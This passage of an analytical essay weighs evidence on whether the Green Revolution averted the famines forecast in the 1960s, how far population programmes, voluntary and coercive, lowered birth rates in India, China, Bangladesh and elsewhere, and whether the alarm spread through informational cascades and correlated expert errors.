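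| 1956 | Mexico grows all the wheat it needs |
| 1960 | The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines |
| 1962 | Mexican farmers get semi-dwarf wheat, and the rice institute makes the cross that produces its variety IR8 |
| 1963 | Borlaug brings semi-dwarf wheat seed to India |
| 1965 | India and Pakistan release Mexican semi-dwarf wheats to their farmers |
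| 1966 | The rice institute releases IR8, and India buys 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed wheat |
| March 1968 | William Gaud, head of the US foreign aid agency, coins the name "Green Revolution" |
| Spring 1968 | India harvests 16.5 million tonnes of wheat, against a previous record of 12.3 million |
| May 1968 | *The Population Bomb* goes on sale |

A reader of the farm literature could therefore have known that Mexico had more than tripled its wheat yields, that a similar rice existed, and that Asian farmers were planting both on a large scale. Ehrlich cited Lester Brown's estimate of 16 million acres, so he knew much of this. But his book went to press before anyone could measure the Indian harvest of 1968, which was the clearest sign that the seeds worked outside Mexico.

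A reader also could not have known whether the new seeds would hold up against pests and disease. Ehrlich's worry about pests was reasonable, because a virus and the brown planthopper, an insect, badly damaged the new rice in the early 1970s. Breeders responded with resistant varieties and had to keep developing new ones. *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) reports an Indian estimate that the first short rices alone would have spread to only about 35% of the suitable land. Later, more resistant generations raised the share above 80%.

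### Estimates of a world without the new seeds

The economists Evenson and Gollin estimated what would have happened without the new seeds, using studies of 11 crops and more than 8,000 varieties released between 1965 and 1998. For each crop, they multiplied the share of land planted with new varieties by the extra yield those varieties gave. They then removed this gain from developing countries in a computer model of world farm trade, left rich countries' progress unchanged, and let prices, planting and trade adjust.

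They calculated a low and a high figure for each effect. The low figure removes only the gains from breeding. The high figure also removes a quarter of all other gains in farm productivity, on the assumption that better seeds had encouraged them. They summarised their results in *Science* in 2003 as *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*. *Green Revolution Counterfactuals* (Evenson, Rosegrant and colleagues, 2006) gives results for individual crops, and *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health* gives the loss of calories.

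| Without the new varieties | Estimated difference by about 2000 |
|---|---|
| Price of food crops | 35–66% higher |
| Price of rice | 80–124% higher |
| Price of wheat | 29–61% higher |
| Output of food crops | 8–12% lower |
| Calories available per person | 11–13% lower |
| Malnourished young children in developing countries | 32–42 million more |

Without the Green Revolution, the losses would have been smaller than the yield gains might suggest, because higher grain prices would have led farmers in rich countries to grow and export more, and farmers everywhere to plough more land. Rice prices would have risen most, probably because rich countries export much less rice than wheat. Most of the harm would have been in South Asia, where the share of malnourished children would have been 12 to 15 percentage points higher.

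Gollin and two new co-authors later tried to avoid relying on a trade model. Breeders had released improved varieties at different times for different crops, such as the mid-1960s for wheat, rice and maize and the 1980s for cassava and sorghum. The economists compared crops within the same country and year, so that a drought or new policy affecting all crops would not distort the result. Before a release, the crop's yield followed the same trend as the others. Ten years after the release, it was 9% higher relative to the others, and after forty years it was 75% higher.

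They next compared whole countries according to what their farmers had grown before 1965. Countries that grew mostly rice and wheat benefited earlier than those that grew cassava or millet. From this they estimated that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left average income in the developing world 17% lower in 2010, and its population 223 million larger. If the Green Revolution had never happened, yields would have been 49% lower in 2010 and average income 51% lower. Gollin and colleagues distrust these last figures, since companies or national institutes would probably have bred similar crops eventually. Even in that scenario, yields were above their 1964 level.

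More food lowered death rates, but it lowered birth rates by more, probably because better-off parents chose to have fewer children and keep them in school longer. Population therefore grew more slowly, the reverse of what Malthus would have predicted.

### Would hundreds of millions have starved?

None of these estimates measures famine deaths. The closest is a 2020 study of infant mortality by Jan von der Goltz and five co-authors. It matched health surveys covering more than 600,000 children in 37 countries with maps of where the new crops spread. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* reports the study's main result, that by 2000 the crops were preventing 3 to 6 million infant deaths a year. The researchers found that the crops had cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, which gives about the same total when applied to the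 roughly 120 million babies born in developing countries each year.

The more than 100 million child deaths prevented were spread over four decades, mostly after 1980, because farmers adopted the seeds gradually. According to the study, raising the share of land under new varieties from nothing to half prevents 33 to 38 infant deaths per 1,000 births. In the mid-1970s the share was about a fifth, which implies that the seeds prevented some 14 deaths per 1,000. With about 100 million births a year, that makes about 14 million infant deaths prevented over the decade, far fewer than the 200 million or more deaths Ehrlich had forecast.

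A rough check using different data gives a similar result. Evenson and colleagues estimated that a drop of 100 calories per person per day goes with about 0.45 more deaths per 1,000 people a year. By that estimate, losing 12% of the calories available in 2000, or about 300 per person per day, would have added about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year in developing countries. Ehrlich's forecast implied a rise of about five per 1,000 worldwide, a quarter of a century earlier.

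If India's wheat yields had stayed at their 1964–65 level, the land sown with wheat in 1971–72 would have produced about 17.5 million tonnes instead of 26.4 million. The difference of about 9 million tonnes was slightly less than India had imported in 1966, and enough to feed about 50 million people for a year at Indian consumption levels of the time.

So the forecast would very probably have failed even without the Green Revolution, though there would have been much more hunger. The main reason to doubt this is that famine deaths do not rise smoothly as food gets scarcer. By Amartya Sen's calculation, Bengal had only about 5% less rice in 1943 than its average for the previous five years, but two to three million people died. In 1973 and 1974, when grain stores were nearly empty everywhere, losing several million more tonnes could have set off panic buying and a famine in South Asia that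 models assuming gradual change would not predict. Such a famine could have killed millions of people, conceivably tens of millions.

No comparable calculation supports the figure of a billion lives saved. In a 1997 profile of Borlaug in *The Atlantic*, the journalist Gregg Easterbrook wrote that Borlaug's kind of farming might have prevented a billion deaths, and others have repeated the number without the "might". For comparison, only about 1.2 billion people died of any cause in developing countries between 1970 and 2000.

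### The Indian drought of 1965 to 1967

Some historians doubt that there was any catastrophe to prevent, even in India. GMWatch's *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019) reprints a summary of their work by the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, who draws mainly on Nick Cullather's history *The Hungry World* (2010) and Kapil Subramanian's 2015 doctoral thesis about Indian irrigation. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified crops, whose makers often invoke Borlaug.

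Stone attributes India's imports of American wheat to economic policy rather than overpopulation. Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister until 1964, gave priority to heavy industry and wanted cheap food for factory workers. The United States had surplus wheat to dispose of and supplied it on easy terms. The imports lowered the prices Indian farmers could get, so they grew less grain than they might have. The Indian government also encouraged them to grow jute for export, and American companies used much of it for grain sacks. On this account, the shipments that Ehrlich and others took as proof of overpopulation helped cause the shortage.

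Then the monsoon failed two years in a row. India's grain harvest fell from 89 million tonnes in 1964–65 to 72 million in 1965–66 and 74 million in 1966–67. The population was growing by about 10 million people a year, which raised the need for grain by less than 2 million tonnes a year. The weather therefore accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the new shortfall in the first year of drought. Up to 1964–65, the grain harvest had been growing faster than the population.

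Bihar, a poor state in the northeast, suffered most, and its grain harvest in 1966–67 was more than two-fifths below normal. President Johnson and American newspapers spoke of famine, and the state government formally declared one in several districts in April 1967. It opened free kitchens and employed people on public works, while American wheat supplied the ration shops. Stone says that Indian officials called the famine a sham and that reporters could not find starving peasants, but the state's declaration makes this account too simple. Researchers have since found little sign of a large rise in deaths, but the relief effort may be the reason.

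Stone argues that the Green Revolution saved about zero lives in India, because hardly anyone starved during the worst drought in decades, so there was little reason to expect starvation after the rains came back. But India got through that drought by importing some 19 million tonnes of grain. By 1973 it had about 80 million more people, the American surplus was gone, and world prices had soared. A drought like that of 1965 would have been much harder to survive then, particularly without the extra wheat from the Green Revolution.

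### Did food production speed up?

Stone also argues from output figures. India's total grain output grew by 2.8% a year before the Green Revolution and by 1.9% during it, and growth in rice slowed from 3.5% to 1.9%. In a later essay, The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint*, he claims more mildly that growth returned to its earlier rate. Either way, the wheat boom seems to have displaced other crops. African Arguments' *New research further debunks legend of the Green Revolution* reports his explanation that the government began paying more for wheat and farmers switched to it.

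The harvest of 1967–68 supports him. Grain output rose by 21 million tonnes that year, but wheat contributed only about a quarter of the increase. Most of the rest came from crops that had few or no new varieties, so rain must have been the main cause. Over the longer run, production of pulses such as lentils and chickpeas, an important source of protein for people who eat little meat, fell. India harvested about 12 million tonnes in 1964–65 and less than 11 million in 1980–81, when it had some 200 million more people. The total grain available per person was almost the same in 1979 as in 1965.

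William Paddock, who co-wrote *Famine 1975!*, had made a similar argument in a 1970 article, "How Green Is the Green Revolution?", in which he credited much of the gain to subsidies, irrigation and good weather. Paddock concluded that famine was still a danger, while Stone concludes that it never was.

However, growth rates in Indian farming depend heavily on which years are compared. The grain harvest grew by 3.0% a year from 1967–68 to 1978–79, but by 1.2% a year if the period ends one year later, in the drought of 1979–80. It is fairer to compare two years with good rains, such as 1964–65 and 1970–71. Output rose by 19 million tonnes between those years, and wheat supplied about 60% of the increase.

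India was also running out of new land. The area under grain grew by about 1.2% a year between 1949–50 and 1964–65, but by less than 0.5% a year over the next sixteen years. That accounts for most of the slowdown that Stone reports. Output could keep growing only if yields rose, and tall wheat could not use much more fertiliser. Stone extends the old trend, which assumes that farmers could have kept finding land or raised yields in some other way. They might have, but he does not show how.

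The revisionists are more convincing about what else the harvests needed. Subramanian emphasises tube wells, which gave farmers water when they wanted it. Kumar, whose history is reviewed in The Wire's *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, points out that Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh, where the new wheat did best, already had canals, improved seed and many farmers who owned their land. The new crops also took far more fertiliser. Indian farmers used about 8 kilograms per tonne of food in 1965 and more than 40 by 1980. There may be no good way to work out what share of the harvest was due to seeds alone, since short wheat yields little without water and fertiliser, and fertiliser on tall wheat is mostly wasted.

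This problem also affects the counterfactual estimates. Gollin and colleagues compared crops within a country, but if farmers gave the new wheat their best water and most of their fertiliser, some of its advantage came from those rather than from breeding. IATP, an American institute critical of industrial farming, complains that Evenson and Gollin's case amounts to saying that an alternative is hard to imagine. That is not a fair description of their simulation, but they did write something similar. Mantell (2003) quotes them as saying it is "unclear what alternative scenario" would have met the needs of so many people with less harm to the environment.

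Stone's conclusion is about India and mostly about famine, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the crops saved infants. Most of those infants would have died of ordinary illnesses made worse by poor diets, in years without a declared famine. In India's next great drought, in 1979–80, the grain harvest fell by 17%, nearly as steep a drop as in 1965–66. This time the government had about 20 million tonnes in store, much of it wheat from Punjab, and the country avoided both famine and large imports.

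### Did fear of famine bring about the remedy?

If people bred the new crops because they feared famine, the alarm could have been a self-defeating prediction, one that didn't come true because people acted on it. *The Population Bomb* cannot have had this effect, since India and Pakistan were already growing the new wheat when it came out, but earlier warnings might have.

Fear of overpopulation had little to do with how the work began. The Rockefeller Foundation went to Mexico in 1943, five years before the books by Vogt and Osborn, and its stated aim was to help poor farmers grow more and eat better. By 1951 its reasons had changed. In a paper for the trustees on the world food problem, its agricultural advisers described populations pressing on their food supply, warned that Communists were exploiting hunger in Asia, and recommended extending the Mexican approach to other countries. The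 historian John Perkins, in *Geopolitics and the Green Revolution* (1997), argues that American officials and foundations had come to believe that population growth led to hunger, hunger to revolution, and revolution to war. Gollin and colleagues attribute the timing of the early research to both humanitarian concern and the Cold War.

The link is clearer in India. A team from the Ford Foundation warned in 1959 that the country would be 28 million tonnes short of grain by 1965–66 unless it raised production much faster. The government responded with a programme that concentrated fertiliser, credit and advice in selected districts. The two-year drought and American pressure over food aid then made ministers willing to take a risk on foreign seed. Worry about population growth therefore helped to spread the new crops in Asia, along with anti-Communism and drought.

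That gives some credit to the people who worried in the 1950s, but not to the forecasters of 1967 and 1968. The Paddocks proposed giving up on India, and Ehrlich agreed, while the Green Revolution was reaching Indian farmers. Following their advice would have ended the wheat shipments just before the new harvests came in.

Borlaug did more than anyone to disprove the famine forecasts, but he thought they would come true in the end unless birth rates fell, which makes him an awkward hero for people who think the alarm was foolish. In his Nobel lecture in December 1970, he called the Green Revolution "a temporary success" that had given humanity "a breathing space" of about three decades, if governments made full use of it. He complained that most people still didn't understand the danger of the "Population Monster", and he wanted those working to grow more food to join forces with those working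 for population control. Stone writes that Borlaug used his Nobel Prize to claim victory for food production over human reproduction, but the lecture was much gloomier than that.

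## Did population control lower birth rates, and at what cost?

Birth rates were already falling in parts of the world when Borlaug gave his Nobel lecture in 1970. According to Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*, the world's total fertility rate was about five children per woman until 1965. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at 2.25. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think fertility probably fell this year below the level that keeps the population steady in the long run, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news report on their August 2026 paper. Falling fertility is why population growth has slowed since its peak in the 1960s.

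David Lam reproduces UN estimates of total fertility for nine large countries, including the four below (Lam 2021, *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women's health*).

| Country | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Brazil | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| China | 5.8 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
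| India | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Few people in the 1960s expected birth rates to fall as fast as they did. Britain took 95 years to go from more than six children per woman to fewer than three, while China took 11 years and Iran took 10.

The fall in birth rates came too late to explain why the predicted famines of the 1970s did not happen. India's total fertility went from 5.6 in 1970 to 5.2 in 1975. With about 22 million births a year, India had about four million fewer people by 1975 than it would have had at the old rate, out of more than 600 million. Those four million would all have been small children, who eat little. Even in China, where births fell much faster, the difference by 1975 was only two or three percent. The Ehrlichs' argument that lower birth rates helped to prevent famine may hold for later decades, but it does not explain why a forecast about the 1970s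 failed.

### Did women want fewer children?

Families may be large because couples cannot get contraceptives, or because they want many children. In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, World Bank economist Pritchett (1994) tried to find out which mattered more, using surveys that asked women in poor countries how many children they wanted. For each country he compared the actual fertility rate with a "desired" rate, which leaves out births beyond the number a woman said she wanted. In Cameroon in 1978 the actual rate was 6.4 and the desired rate 6.1. In Sri Lanka in 1987 they were 2.6 and 2.2.

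Across 57 countries, differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90% of the differences in actual fertility. Pritchett concluded that family planning programmes explained at most 5%. In 17 countries with two surveys taken 7 to 12 years apart, actual fertility fell by 1.08 births on average and desired fertility by 1.32. The gap between the two widened in eleven of these countries, but it should have narrowed if better access to contraceptives had driven the decline. Pritchett reasoned that contraceptives cost very little compared with raising a child, so couples who really want to stop having children will usually manage to.

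A mother may not like to admit that she did not want her youngest child, so Pritchett also used questions about future births, which give her less reason to adjust her answer. Miller and Babiarz (2014), in *Family Planning*, a review of the evidence, point out that even then, a woman who expects a quarrel with her husband over contraception may have the quarrel in mind when she says how many children she wants. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with Pritchett that social and economic conditions mattered a great deal, but disagreed that programmes had only a small effect.

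John Bongaarts objects that differences between countries at one time are a poor guide to how each country changes. In *Fertility transitions in the Global South* (2024), he prefers studies that followed countries over time. These attribute 53% to 74% of the decline in fertility to people wanting fewer children. By that measure, the rest came from couples getting better at avoiding unwanted births, which is where contraceptive services can help most.

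Our World in Data's review of the research gives most weight to women's education and child survival in explaining why people came to want smaller families. When Nigeria introduced free primary schooling for everyone, each extra year of school reduced the number of children a woman had early in life by about 0.25. Parents who expect all their children to live also have less reason to have extra ones.

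But governments were also trying to change how many children people wanted. India covered walls with the slogan "Have only two or three children, that's enough", and South Korea told parents to stop at two, whether they had boys or girls. If such campaigns worked, they lowered the number of children women said they wanted in surveys. Pritchett's method would then attribute the campaigns' effect on births to parents' wishes.

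### The Matlab experiment

The best-known test of a family planning programme took place in Matlab, a poor rural district of Bangladesh. In October 1977 a research centre began sending trained local women to about half of the district's villages. These workers visited each married woman of childbearing age every two weeks and offered free pills, condoms, injections and intrauterine devices (IUDs). Women in the other villages had only the ordinary government service.

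Within 18 months, the share of women using contraception in the visited villages rose from 7% to 33%. By 1980, total fertility was 5.1 births per woman there and 6.7 in the comparison villages. The lasting effect was smaller than this gap of 1.6 births. Lam reports that women who were of childbearing age when the visits began ended up with 0.5 to 0.7 fewer children than women in the comparison villages. Many had already had children by 1977, and many used contraception to space their births, which temporarily lowers the fertility rate even if women have just as many children in the end.

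Pritchett accepts that the programme worked but thinks it cost too much for other countries to copy. By his figures, a woman of 35 would have had more than 300 visits by 1994. Preventing one birth cost about $180, or 120% of Bangladesh's yearly output per person.

The design has weaknesses too. Miller and Babiarz describe the experiment as randomised, but according to Lam the visited villages formed a single block, with the comparison villages on either side. The two groups did look very similar at the start. *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence* emphasises that the project also provided health care for mothers and children, so it did not test contraception alone. Because both groups had the government's service, the experiment measured what intensive visiting added to an ordinary programme and could not show what would have happened without one.

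Across Bangladesh, fertility fell by nearly five births per woman between 1975 and 2019. The Matlab effect of 0.5 to 0.7 births is only 10 to 15% of that decline. Yet *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* attributes the national decline largely to family planning, because births fell while the country was still poor. Both could be true if the ordinary family planning service caused much of the decline everywhere, but Matlab provides no evidence that it did.

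### Comparing countries' programmes

The economists de Silva and Tenreyro (2017), in *Population-Control Policies and Fertility Convergence*, argue that population programmes probably played a central part in lowering birth rates. Women in richer countries have fewer children, but they argue that rising incomes explain only part of the fall. In 2013, women had about two fewer children than women in equally rich countries had in 1960. Based on the 1960 pattern, average incomes in 2013 would have gone with about four children per woman, but the actual figure was 2.5. Governments took up population control over the same period, and by 1976, 40 countries with 58% of the world's people had an official policy of lowering fertility.

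De Silva and Tenreyro compared each country's fall in fertility between 1960 and 2013 with its spending on family planning per person from the 1970s to the 1990s. They allowed for changes in income, schooling, infant deaths and the growth of cities, which left them with 37 countries. The countries that spent more had larger falls, and so did those that scored higher on an index of government effort. By their figures, doubling the spending went with an extra fall of about 0.3 births. (They write that 1% more funding went with a 5% reduction in fertility, but they measured spending as a logarithm, so the reduction should be about 0.05%.)

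The main objection is that causation may run the other way, since a government is likely to spend more on family planning where couples are already asking for it. De Silva and Tenreyro say that proving cause and effect is beyond the scope of their essay. In a later paper, *The fall in global fertility* (2020), they simulated the fall in fertility with and without population policies, and found that it would have been much more gradual without them. But that result depends on how strongly policies in the model change people's idea of a normal family size.

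Brazil is a difficult case for their view. India began the first national population programme in 1952, while Brazil's military government of the 1970s opposed birth control and left it to a private organisation. Yet fertility fell sooner and further in Brazil. Commercial television was one influence. The economists La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea found that births fell more in areas that received the Globo network, whose soap operas were full of glamorous women with one child or none. The effect was about as large as that of 1.6 more years of schooling for women. So changing people's idea of a normal family can lower fertility, as de Silva and Tenreyro suppose, even without a population programme.

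### How much of the fall could the alarm claim?

Miller and Babiarz searched 9,501 studies of family planning in poor and middle-income countries and kept the 30 with the most reliable methods. In the studies that found an effect on births, programmes explained 4% to 20% of the decline. Applied to the whole world, that would be 0.1 to 0.6 of the 2.75 births per woman by which fertility has fallen. Leaving out the studies that found no effect biases this range upward. Comparing one district with another may bias it downward, because the comparison misses the effect of a national campaign that changes opinion in both. A fair guess is that programmes caused a twentieth to a fifth of the decline, and possibly more in countries where the government pushed hard.

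Most of that share is due to the worries of the 1950s and early 1960s, when foundations and campaigners were persuading governments to act. Little of it can be due to *The Population Bomb*, because American aid for population programmes began rising three years before the book appeared, from $10.5 million in 1965 to $45.4 million in 1969 and $123 million in 1972. Some of the programmes would have existed without any alarm, because women wanted contraception for their own reasons.

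### Wheat for India

During the Indian drought of 1965 to 1967, President Johnson approved wheat shipments only a few weeks' supply at a time, to keep pressing India to invest in farming and, secondarily, to do more to lower its birth rate. The Food for Peace Act of 1966 extended the principle to other countries by requiring the president to consider each one's efforts on food production and population growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, an essay comparing population control with eugenics, says that Johnson made aid conditional on sterilising large numbers of people. That describes his demands too narrowly, and most of the wheat did arrive.

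Indian officials nevertheless responded to the pressure by setting targets for IUDs and having staff fit them in large numbers, often with no doctor nearby to treat the bleeding and infections that followed. Stories of the side effects spread, and women began to refuse the device. The government then relied more on sterilisation, paying both the patient and whoever brought them in.

### India's Emergency

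In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties after a court found her guilty of breaking election law. Her son Sanjay, who held no public office, made sterilisation one of his causes. The health minister, Karan Singh, had told the UN population conference in 1974 that development was the best contraceptive. In April 1976 he announced a policy that raised payments for sterilisation and allowed states to make it compulsory.

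Officials recorded about 2.7 million sterilisations in the year to March 1976 and 8.3 million in the year after. No state ever brought a compulsory sterilisation law into force, though Maharashtra's legislature passed one. Officials used other kinds of pressure, which Astral Codex Ten describes:

- Sanjay Gandhi gave the head of each state government a quota, and officials who exceeded theirs won medals.
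- Government employees lost pay or promotion until they had the operation or brought in enough other people.
- People needed a sterilisation certificate to draw a salary, renew a rickshaw licence or get free hospital treatment.
- Schools punished pupils whose parents had not had the operation.
- Police took poor men from railway stations and bus stops, whatever their age and whether or not they were married.

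Nobody knows how many people truly consented, and Astral Codex Ten guesses that well under half did. A commission of inquiry under J. C. Shah, a former chief justice, later recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the sterilisations. It also received more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

Even so, the campaign had little visible effect on India's birth rate. Total fertility fell by 0.4 children per woman between 1970 and 1975, by 0.4 between 1975 and 1980, and by 0.3 between 1980 and 1985. Officials had quotas for the number of operations, so sterilising an old man counted as much as sterilising a young father. Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977, and sterilisations dropped to under a million in the following year. After that, the programme mostly sterilised women.

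The World Bank's role is harder to establish. According to Astral Codex Ten, the bank made its support for India conditional on more sterilisations. The bank had certainly been lending to India's family planning programme since 1972, and its president, Robert McNamara, praised the government's efforts during the campaign. The loans and praise gave the campaign money and respectability, but they are not evidence that the bank demanded it, and the central government in Delhi set the quotas.

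### China's one-child policy

China's fertility fell from 5.7 to 2.6 births per woman during the 1970s, and most of that fall came before the government began limiting couples to one child in 1979 and 1980. From 1973, the "later, longer, fewer" campaign had told people to marry later, wait three or four years between births and have fewer children. De Silva and Tenreyro cite the economist Junsen Zhang, who thinks the one-child policy therefore explains only a small part of the decline. Fertility was slightly higher in 1985 than in 1980. It fell again in the 1990s, when the policy was still in force but China was also becoming richer very quickly.

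The sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai argued in 2015 that Chinese officials were already forcing women to have IUDs and abortions during the birth control campaign of the 1970s. The fall in fertility that decade therefore should not be counted as a success for voluntary family planning. The three also reject the Chinese government's claim that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births, because it does not account for how far fertility would have fallen without the policy.

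China's one-child policy was at its harshest in 1983, when doctors sterilised about 20 million people, most of them women, and performed 14 million abortions. Couples who broke the rules faced heavy fines or lost their jobs. Many parents who could have only one child made sure it was a boy. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point* cites an estimate of 20 million "missing girls", who were aborted because of their sex or died after birth. Some of these girls would be missing even without the policy, because parents in India and South Korea also aborted girls. In 2016, the government began letting all couples have two children.

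The reasons China chose such an extreme rule are disputed. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that Song Jian, an engineer who worked on guiding missiles, played a large part. On a visit to Europe in 1978, Song came across mathematical work on population in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*. This work treated the birth rate as a control for steering a population, much as an engineer steers a missile. Song and his colleagues then projected China's population over a century at different birth rates. They calculated that it would exceed four billion by 2080 with three children per woman, but would be about 370 million with one. They thought the ideal was 650 to 700 million, which made one child per couple look like the only scientific choice.

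Song's projections followed correctly from the birth rates he assumed, but he held each rate fixed for a century, and the ideal population was based on guesses about food, water and living standards. Social scientists warned that the country would age and that farmers would resist. Greenhalgh argues that they lost the argument because Song had computers and the prestige of the weapons programme at a time when China's leaders wanted policy to be scientific.

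Other scholars doubt that the models were decisive in shaping the policy. The political scientist Tyrene White traces it to an older belief that a planned economy should plan births along with steel and grain. Liang Zhongtang, who opposed the policy at the time and later wrote its history, points out that senior leaders were calling for one child per couple in the summer of 1979. Song did not present his results to population specialists until that December. If these dates are right, the models cannot have started the move towards one child. They may still have helped turn a strong recommendation into a rule for nearly everyone, and they gave the leaders a scientific argument for it.

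### Voluntary and coercive programmes compared

Thailand makes a good comparison with China because it had a large programme that supplied and cheerfully advertised contraceptives without limiting how many children people could have. Its total fertility fell from 5.6 births per woman in 1970 to 2.1 in 1990, while China's fell from 5.7 to 2.3. The countries differed in many other ways, but the comparison provides no evidence that compulsion achieved more.

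Amartya Sen made a similar point about the Indian state of Kerala, where nearly everyone could read. In a passage that Our World in Data quotes, he credits its fertility rate of 1.7, then lower than China's, to education and public debate, "with no coercion". That is a little too generous, because Kerala had also paid people about a month's income to be sterilised. Such a payment is not force, but someone who needs money for food may find it very hard to refuse an operation that is difficult to reverse.

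The two approaches differed much more in the harm they did than in their effect on births. Lam reports that children born in the visited villages of Matlab later did better on cognitive tests and stayed in school longer than children in the comparison villages. Their mothers gained less than expected, and after thirty-five years their health was no better than that of mothers in the comparison villages, and slightly worse on some measures. This was a disappointing result for a health programme, but far less serious than what happened in India in 1976.

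A voluntary programme could still turn into a coercive one. Merchant and Grace point out that demographers who advised governments in the 1960s aimed to lower the national birth rate rather than to meet the needs of individual couples. If a clinic's job is to lower the birth rate, a woman's decision to have a fourth child counts as a failure, and the staff have a reason to change her mind. India had both targets and payments for years before the Emergency.

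### What Ehrlich advocated and what he caused

Ehrlich openly supported the use of force. He backed a plan by India's health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, to sterilise fathers of three or more children, and wanted the United States to help carry it out with helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". He is responsible for recommending it, whether or not anyone took his advice.

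Astral Codex Ten goes further and says that Ehrlich's ideas led to several million forced sterilisations, which is much harder to support. Chandrasekhar made his proposal in 1967, before *The Population Bomb* came out, and Indian officials had been paying for sterilisations since the 1950s. The 1976 campaign depended on Sanjay Gandhi's power and the suspension of civil liberties. The Breakthrough Institute says Ehrlich inspired China's one-child policy but gives no evidence. In Greenhalgh's account, the foreign influence on Song came from European engineers and the Club of Rome.

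The wider alarm was more to blame, because it led governments and lenders to set targets, fund them and tolerate harsh methods of meeting them. Even people who hated the methods could think them necessary. After the Emergency, a West European economist told *The Washington Post* that compulsory sterilisation was "an obscenity", but that India could not cope with its population unless birth control was compulsory. India's fertility has since fallen by more than half without compulsory sterilisation.

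## Was the alarm herding or a reasonable reading of the evidence?

People often copied one another in spreading the alarm, but copying mattered far more for some claims than for others. A belief that spreads by copying can also be true. Most people in the 1960s who expected the world population to pass six billion by 2000 were relying on the United Nations' forecast, and they were right. A failed forecast also doesn't prove bad reasoning, since someone who gives a disaster a 20% chance thinks it probably won't happen.

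### How sensible people can copy a mistake

The standard model of copying comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In an informational cascade, it makes sense for each person to follow those who went before and ignore their own information.

In a simple model, people decide one after another whether to sign a warning. Before anyone has evidence, the danger is as likely to be real as not. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and sees what earlier people decided but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

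Suppose that the danger is not real. The first person follows their own evidence, so there is a 30% chance that they wrongly sign. If they do, and the second person's evidence also points to danger, the second person signs too. If it points the other way, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin. After two people, there are three possibilities:

- Both have wrongly signed: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5%.
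- Both have rightly refused: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 59.5%.
- They disagree: 21%. Their decisions cancel out, and the third person starts afresh.

If the first two people have both signed, the third signs regardless of their own evidence. The first signature makes the odds of danger 7 to 3. The second is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss, but it raises the odds to about 3 to 1. Private evidence against the danger lowers them only to about 1.3 to 1, which still favours signing. The fourth person knows that the third would have signed anyway, so they learn nothing from that signature and face the same choice. They sign too, as does everyone after them.

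When people decide in turn, the group eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. If nineteen people with equally good evidence decided independently and then voted, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. Three independent voters would be wrong 22% of the time, which is still better than a thousand people deciding in turn.

Nobody in this model is foolish or dishonest, and a well-informed person can make the result worse. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of later research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) show that if the first person has slightly better evidence than the others, everyone else follows immediately, and the group's choice depends on that person's evidence alone. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority,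 which stopped junior judges from simply following their elders.

The model fits a petition better than a book. When Planned Parenthood told Joshua Lederberg that fifteen other Nobel laureates had agreed to sign its declaration, he learned their decision but not their reasons. Ehrlich and the Paddocks published their reasons, which readers could check. In the model, people who can see all the earlier evidence eventually reach the right answer. Cascades are also much less likely if people can answer on a fine scale, such as a percentage, because each answer then reflects some of what that person knows.

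Cascades also break easily. However many people have signed, the odds are still only about 3 to 1. One new piece of public evidence against the danger is enough to make the next person consider their own evidence instead of just following the others, even if the new evidence is no better than what each person has in private. A belief that lasts for decades despite contrary evidence therefore needs another explanation.

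### When a thousand opinions count as five

People's errors can also overlap without any copying, because they had the same teachers or read the same figures. Suppose that *n* people each estimate something, that their errors are equally large on average, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical.) The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

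n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 estimates and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 1,000 / 200.8, or about five. Another thousand estimates would add almost nothing, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

Nobody has measured how closely experts' errors about famine were correlated, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how many independent opinions the scientists of the 1960s represented. It does show that a modest correlation greatly reduces how much weight experts' agreement deserves, and that the reduction is the same whether they copied each other or relied on the same harvest reports.

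### Vivid cases and reputations

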